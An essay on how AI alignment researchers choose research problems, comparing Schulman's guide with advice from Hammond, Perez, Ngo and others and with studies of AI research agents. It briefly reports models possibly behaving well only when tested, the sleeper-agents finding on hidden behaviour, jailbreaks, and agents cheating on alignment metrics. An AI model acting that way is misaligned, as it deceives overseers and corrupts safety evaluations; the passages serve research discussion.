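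Someone who works in the new field can help judge whether a newcomer's skills are useful there, which is one reason alignment writers recommend finding a mentor. Xiang and colleagues found that the admission penalty for changing subject was about 74 percent smaller for applicants with a recommendation from someone who had published in the new field. The difference was not statistically significant on their main measure of distance, but it was on both alternative measures. A recommender may have helped these applicants choose a suitable field or simply reassured the admissions committee.

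## How alignment researchers cite and adapt the advice

Few alignment texts cite Schulman's guide by name. One recommended set of advice for doctoral students uses its vocabulary, and several alignment researchers give similar advice in their own words. They also depart from the guide, partly because people in alignment mostly share one goal, stopping AI from causing harm.

### Explicit citations

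The group MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) recommends the guide in the closing session of its course on AI safety. The reading list in MAIA's *Week 8* also includes essays by the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Neel Nanda. The session also teaches people to consider whether a problem is tractable and neglected, which Schulman does not ask directly.

The guide also appears in *List of links for getting into AI safety*, which a newcomer compiled for their own use. It is under general tips on AI research, separate from the links about doing safety research. Neither list includes any comment on the guide. The lists suggest that some people in alignment think it is worth reading, but they don't show that anyone chose a project because of it.

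People outside alignment have said more about how they used the guide. *Personal Research Goals*, a list a student published in response to it, includes the goal of making AI Dungeon 2, a text adventure game, more coherent and more like a game. This goal is about making something work better, so it does not strictly fit Schulman's definition, even though the student admired the guide.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists nine pieces of its favourite advice from technical safety researchers in *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (2025). The list includes Lewis Hammond's advice on doing a PhD in AI safety, which contains Schulman's main distinction, but it does not include Schulman's guide.

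### Hammond's "secret weapon"

Hammond was a doctoral student when he wrote his advice. He says he took most of it from other people's writing, mostly without attribution, and he ends with a list of resources. He tells students to focus on big, important problems and to "be goal-driven, not idea-driven", even if they end up taking small steps. He describes goal-driven research as making something work for the first time, and idea-driven research as making it work better.

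Hammond's definition is almost exactly the same as Schulman's. Hammond doesn't name Schulman there, but the match is too close to be a coincidence. Hammond probably took the distinction from Schulman's guide or from somebody else's notes on it.

He also adds a good deal. Schulman's goals are new AI capabilities, and it is enough that the researcher finds them exciting. Hammond wants each student to write a personal research agenda, different from their supervisor's, that covers three things:

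- how the research would help reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster
- how it fits in with what other people are working on
- how the student's own projects fit into the agenda

Hammond then tells students to work on problems that suit them, asking what their "secret weapon" and "unfair advantage" are. This is much closer to the popular "unique background" version of the advice than anything in the guide. It comes only a few lines after the passage on goal-driven research, so a reader could easily remember both as Schulman's. That may be one way the popular version arose, though there is no direct evidence for it.

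Hammond calls this comparative advantage, but he is really asking what students can do better than other people.

He advises students not to work in crowded areas or play it safe. They should also assume, at least when starting out, that somebody has already done whatever they have in mind, and check. Elsewhere he tempers this advice. He suggests asking senior researchers they admire for problems, and warns that very junior researchers are unlikely to solve hard, important problems easily, so they should balance those with smaller projects.

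Some of the advice is specific to safety. Hammond warns beginners against telling themselves that a project "might help with safety" when its real value is what it teaches them. He thinks it is fine for students to work on problems that other researchers care about more than they do. He describes this as a kind of trade, because those researchers may then take more interest in the students' own priorities. The danger is that students gradually adopt other people's priorities without noticing. Schulman has less reason to worry about this, because it is much easier to tell whether a simulated robot can run than whether a paper has made a future AI system safer.

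### Starting from a problem or from a model

In *How I select alignment research projects*, Anthropic researcher Ethan Perez describes two ways of choosing projects that only partly match Schulman's. Sometimes he works "top-down", starting with a problem he wants to solve and then looking for an approach, which is close to Schulman's goal-driven research. At other times he works "bottom-up". He notices that a technique seems to work, or that a model does something interesting, and pursues it while he figures out which problem it might help with.

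Bottom-up research differs from idea-driven research in that the idea comes from an experiment rather than a paper. Perez once woke up wondering how a model would answer a certain question about its own situation. The question bears on whether models can tell when someone is testing them, which matters since a model that can tell might behave well only during the test. He asked a model the question without first spending half a day reading about the subject. He knew other researchers cared about the subject, and he now had a result to show them.

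Perez can do this because his experiments are quick. Testing a bad idea may take him a few hours, or just a few messages to a model. If the first day goes well, he writes up the results and the motivation, sends them to colleagues, and uses their reactions to decide whether to continue.

He argues for opportunism when a clearly more capable model comes out. Around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, few alignment researchers worked on language models, and there were many easy discoveries. In a day or two of experiments, he found signs that models could learn from written feedback in their prompts. That led to work on training models with written feedback, as an extension of reinforcement learning from human feedback. He encourages his collaborators to play with every new capability for the same reason.

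This argument works only while there are more easy discoveries than people looking for them. Researchers get access to a new model at roughly the same time, much as they read the same papers, so opportunists can duplicate each other's work too. Perez accepts that opportunism is less productive once a subject has received more work. He also thinks some safety problems now have deadlines, which favours working top-down. His example is making models resist jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, because he expected successful jailbreaks to do serious harm soon.

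Many of his projects mix the two approaches. The need to resist jailbreaks came from the top down, but he was willing to use experiments to choose between training the model differently, monitoring its outputs and looking at its internal workings. Schulman worked in much the same way on his running robot, with a fixed goal and an open choice of method.

Perez doesn't recommend his style to everyone. He thinks a purely bottom-up approach will probably work less well for junior researchers unless a mentor can tell them whether their general direction makes sense. It also doesn't suit every question. Before the "sleeper agents" study, which found that safety training sometimes fails to remove hidden behaviour from a model, his colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about which kinds of failure would be worth demonstrating, which no quick experiment could have told him. Perez later added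 that quick, skilful execution can perhaps double the good work done on an existing agenda, but that it is the wrong strategy for someone who finds the existing agendas unpromising.

### Personal fit and mentors

Richard Ngo puts much more weight on personal fit than Schulman does. In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), he defines it as a combination of what someone is really good at and what they really enjoy. He thinks the difference between a great and a mediocre fit outweighs most other differences in impact between jobs in the field.

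Ngo advises people to find their fit by doing concrete projects that quickly show whether they are making progress. With experience, they may start to wonder why everyone else is missing the point or doing something so badly. He takes this as a possible sign of unusual ability, since people's own skills feel normal to them. But the feeling could also come from misunderstanding the subject, and some top researchers told him they had never had it.

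Ngo tells newcomers to AI governance research, which concerns the rules and institutions that control AI, to choose one topic and try to become the expert on it. He lists about two dozen topics that he thinks lack a world expert, such as how to detect data centres or keep tamper-proof records of what AI chips have done. He thinks someone with no background could advance knowledge of one of these topics within six months. The newcomer's advantage comes from choosing a neglected subject and learning it. Schulman similarly tells people outside strong groups to specialise and develop their own perspective.

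Ngo thinks that good mentors are scarce in technical alignment and that finding one should be an inexperienced researcher's main priority. Rogers-Smith agrees in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), which advises people seeking research experience before a PhD to take a topic that interests their supervisor, even if it does nothing for alignment. It warns that pursuing their own ideas at that stage is risky and usually means less mentorship.

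This advice differs from Schulman's mostly in timing. Rogers-Smith says people who can learn to set good, original research agendas should do so, and sees working under a great researcher as the best preparation. Schulman himself began with a goal from his adviser. But some people who wait never switch to setting their own agendas. Rogers-Smith worries about researchers who spend years building skills and then persuade themselves that whatever they are doing already helps.

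Rogers-Smith also distinguishes research leads, who add value mainly by choosing and leading good projects, from contributors, who do so mainly by carrying out projects quickly. Contributors still need some judgment about how to proceed, but they can do useful work on a problem someone else picked. Schulman's claim that choosing problems matters more than technical skill applies mainly to leads.

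### Sharing a goal

When researchers want the same outcome, it matters less who achieves it. Perez says he is often excited when another group takes up a good idea, because he can then work on something else. If he hears that another team has a similar project, he suggests a half-hour conversation to find out what they are doing. He expects the two projects will almost always differ. If they are the same and the other team has made progress, he would join them or change subject.

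Alignment may also be less crowded than most fields. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that there are far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. That would make Schulman's warning about being scooped less urgent, although popular topics can still be crowded.

Sharing a goal makes scooping less harmful to the field, but careers remain just as competitive, so individuals can still lose out. Perez was already an established researcher at a large AI company when he gave the interview. A doctoral student who needs publications may find it harder to be pleased when another group finishes first. Hill and Stein's evidence from structural biology suggests that being scooped hurts novices more than experienced scientists.

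It also means that a successful project can work against the shared goal, a problem Schulman doesn't discuss. Ngo gives an example from scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people supervise more powerful AI. Models can often recognise a good answer better than they can produce one. Closing that gap makes the model more capable, which could be good or bad. Getting the model to correctly explain an answer's flaws in terms people understand is more clearly an advance in alignment.

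Alignment researchers also disagree about how much it should matter that a research direction is neglected. In one online discussion about choosing a direction, a participant argued that a researcher with no particular preferences should look for a relatively neglected direction. The writer who started the discussion replied that hardly anyone studies the Bible for insights into alignment, and that this is no reason to start. A small contribution to a crowded but correct approach could be worth more than a large one to a neglected approach that is probably wrong.

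The participant answered that "neglected" should mean neglected compared with how much work a direction ought to get. Suppose 30 people should be working on evaluations, 10 on a certain theoretical question and none on the Bible, but the actual numbers are 45, 2 and 0. Only the theoretical question is neglected, even though fewer people study the Bible. This definition removes the absurd cases, but a researcher who uses it needs to know how work should be distributed, which is what people in alignment disagree about most.

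They disagreed less about personal strengths. The participant thought that following one's preferences might greatly improve productivity. The other writer agreed that preferences should count, but had warned that an approach that suits someone perfectly is useless if it proves irrelevant. By that reasoning, a researcher does more good working on a promising approach, even at a disadvantage, than on an irrelevant one that suits them. Hammond's question about a secret weapon therefore makes most sense for choosing among directions that already look promising.

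### What AI leaves for human researchers

AI agents can now do much of the work that once gave quick, skilled researchers an advantage. Wen and colleagues built agents that propose ideas, run experiments and improve on the results. The agents outperformed human researchers on an open alignment problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reported a broader test, in which agents repeatedly devised methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception, and tested them on benchmarks. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The best AI methods beat the human ones. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap in safety that the study measured, compared with 20 percent for the human researchers.

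The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic also tried starting the agents off with the human researchers' ideas, but this did not improve their results. This suggests that a distinctive perspective may not stay useful on this kind of problem. But eight hours is not long to develop an original approach, and the agents didn't have to choose which problems to work on or how to measure success.

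The same limit applies to *TasteVal* (Sherburn, October 2026), a test of research taste. *TasteVal* divides taste into choosing interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but it does not test the choice of problem. On eight AI research tasks, the model under test designed the experiments and a separate AI agent wrote the code, so that the model's programming skill would not affect the outcome. The baseline for each task was the best attempt by any of 24 human experts.

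The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.3, so it could match the experts' score with less than half the experimental compute. The estimate is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), but even the low end puts the model ahead of the experts. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much per run. Sherburn found that the multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, though the models' final scores showed no such acceleration.

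Models are much worse at judging which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models prefer the same research proposals as experienced safety researchers do. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for 45 research questions, and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

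Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher had, with high confidence, scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time. Almost all the others were close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

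With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 percentage points, so the ranking of models means little. Some of the failures also look fixable. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its original question, even though they were instructed not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. The researchers and the models may both have judged less well than they could. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models did little reasoning and could not search the web.

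The researchers' disagreement with each other matters just as much for Schulman's advice. Before discussion, counting all their preferences, they agreed only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent after discussion, when Baig and colleagues counted only strong preferences. A newcomer who asks one experienced researcher what to work on, as Schulman suggests, may get a very different answer from another. It might be more useful to ask two researchers to discuss the question before answering.

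People may stay better than AI agents for longer at deciding what to measure and noticing when a measurement is misleading. In three case studies, *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, researchers at Arcadia Impact found that agents often misunderstood the point of an alignment task when the metric captured it poorly, and sometimes cheated to raise their score. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automated alignment research could convince people that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. Catching these errors also takes skill. Each run at Arcadia produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes full of jargon, and the researchers who looked through them often got the wrong impression.
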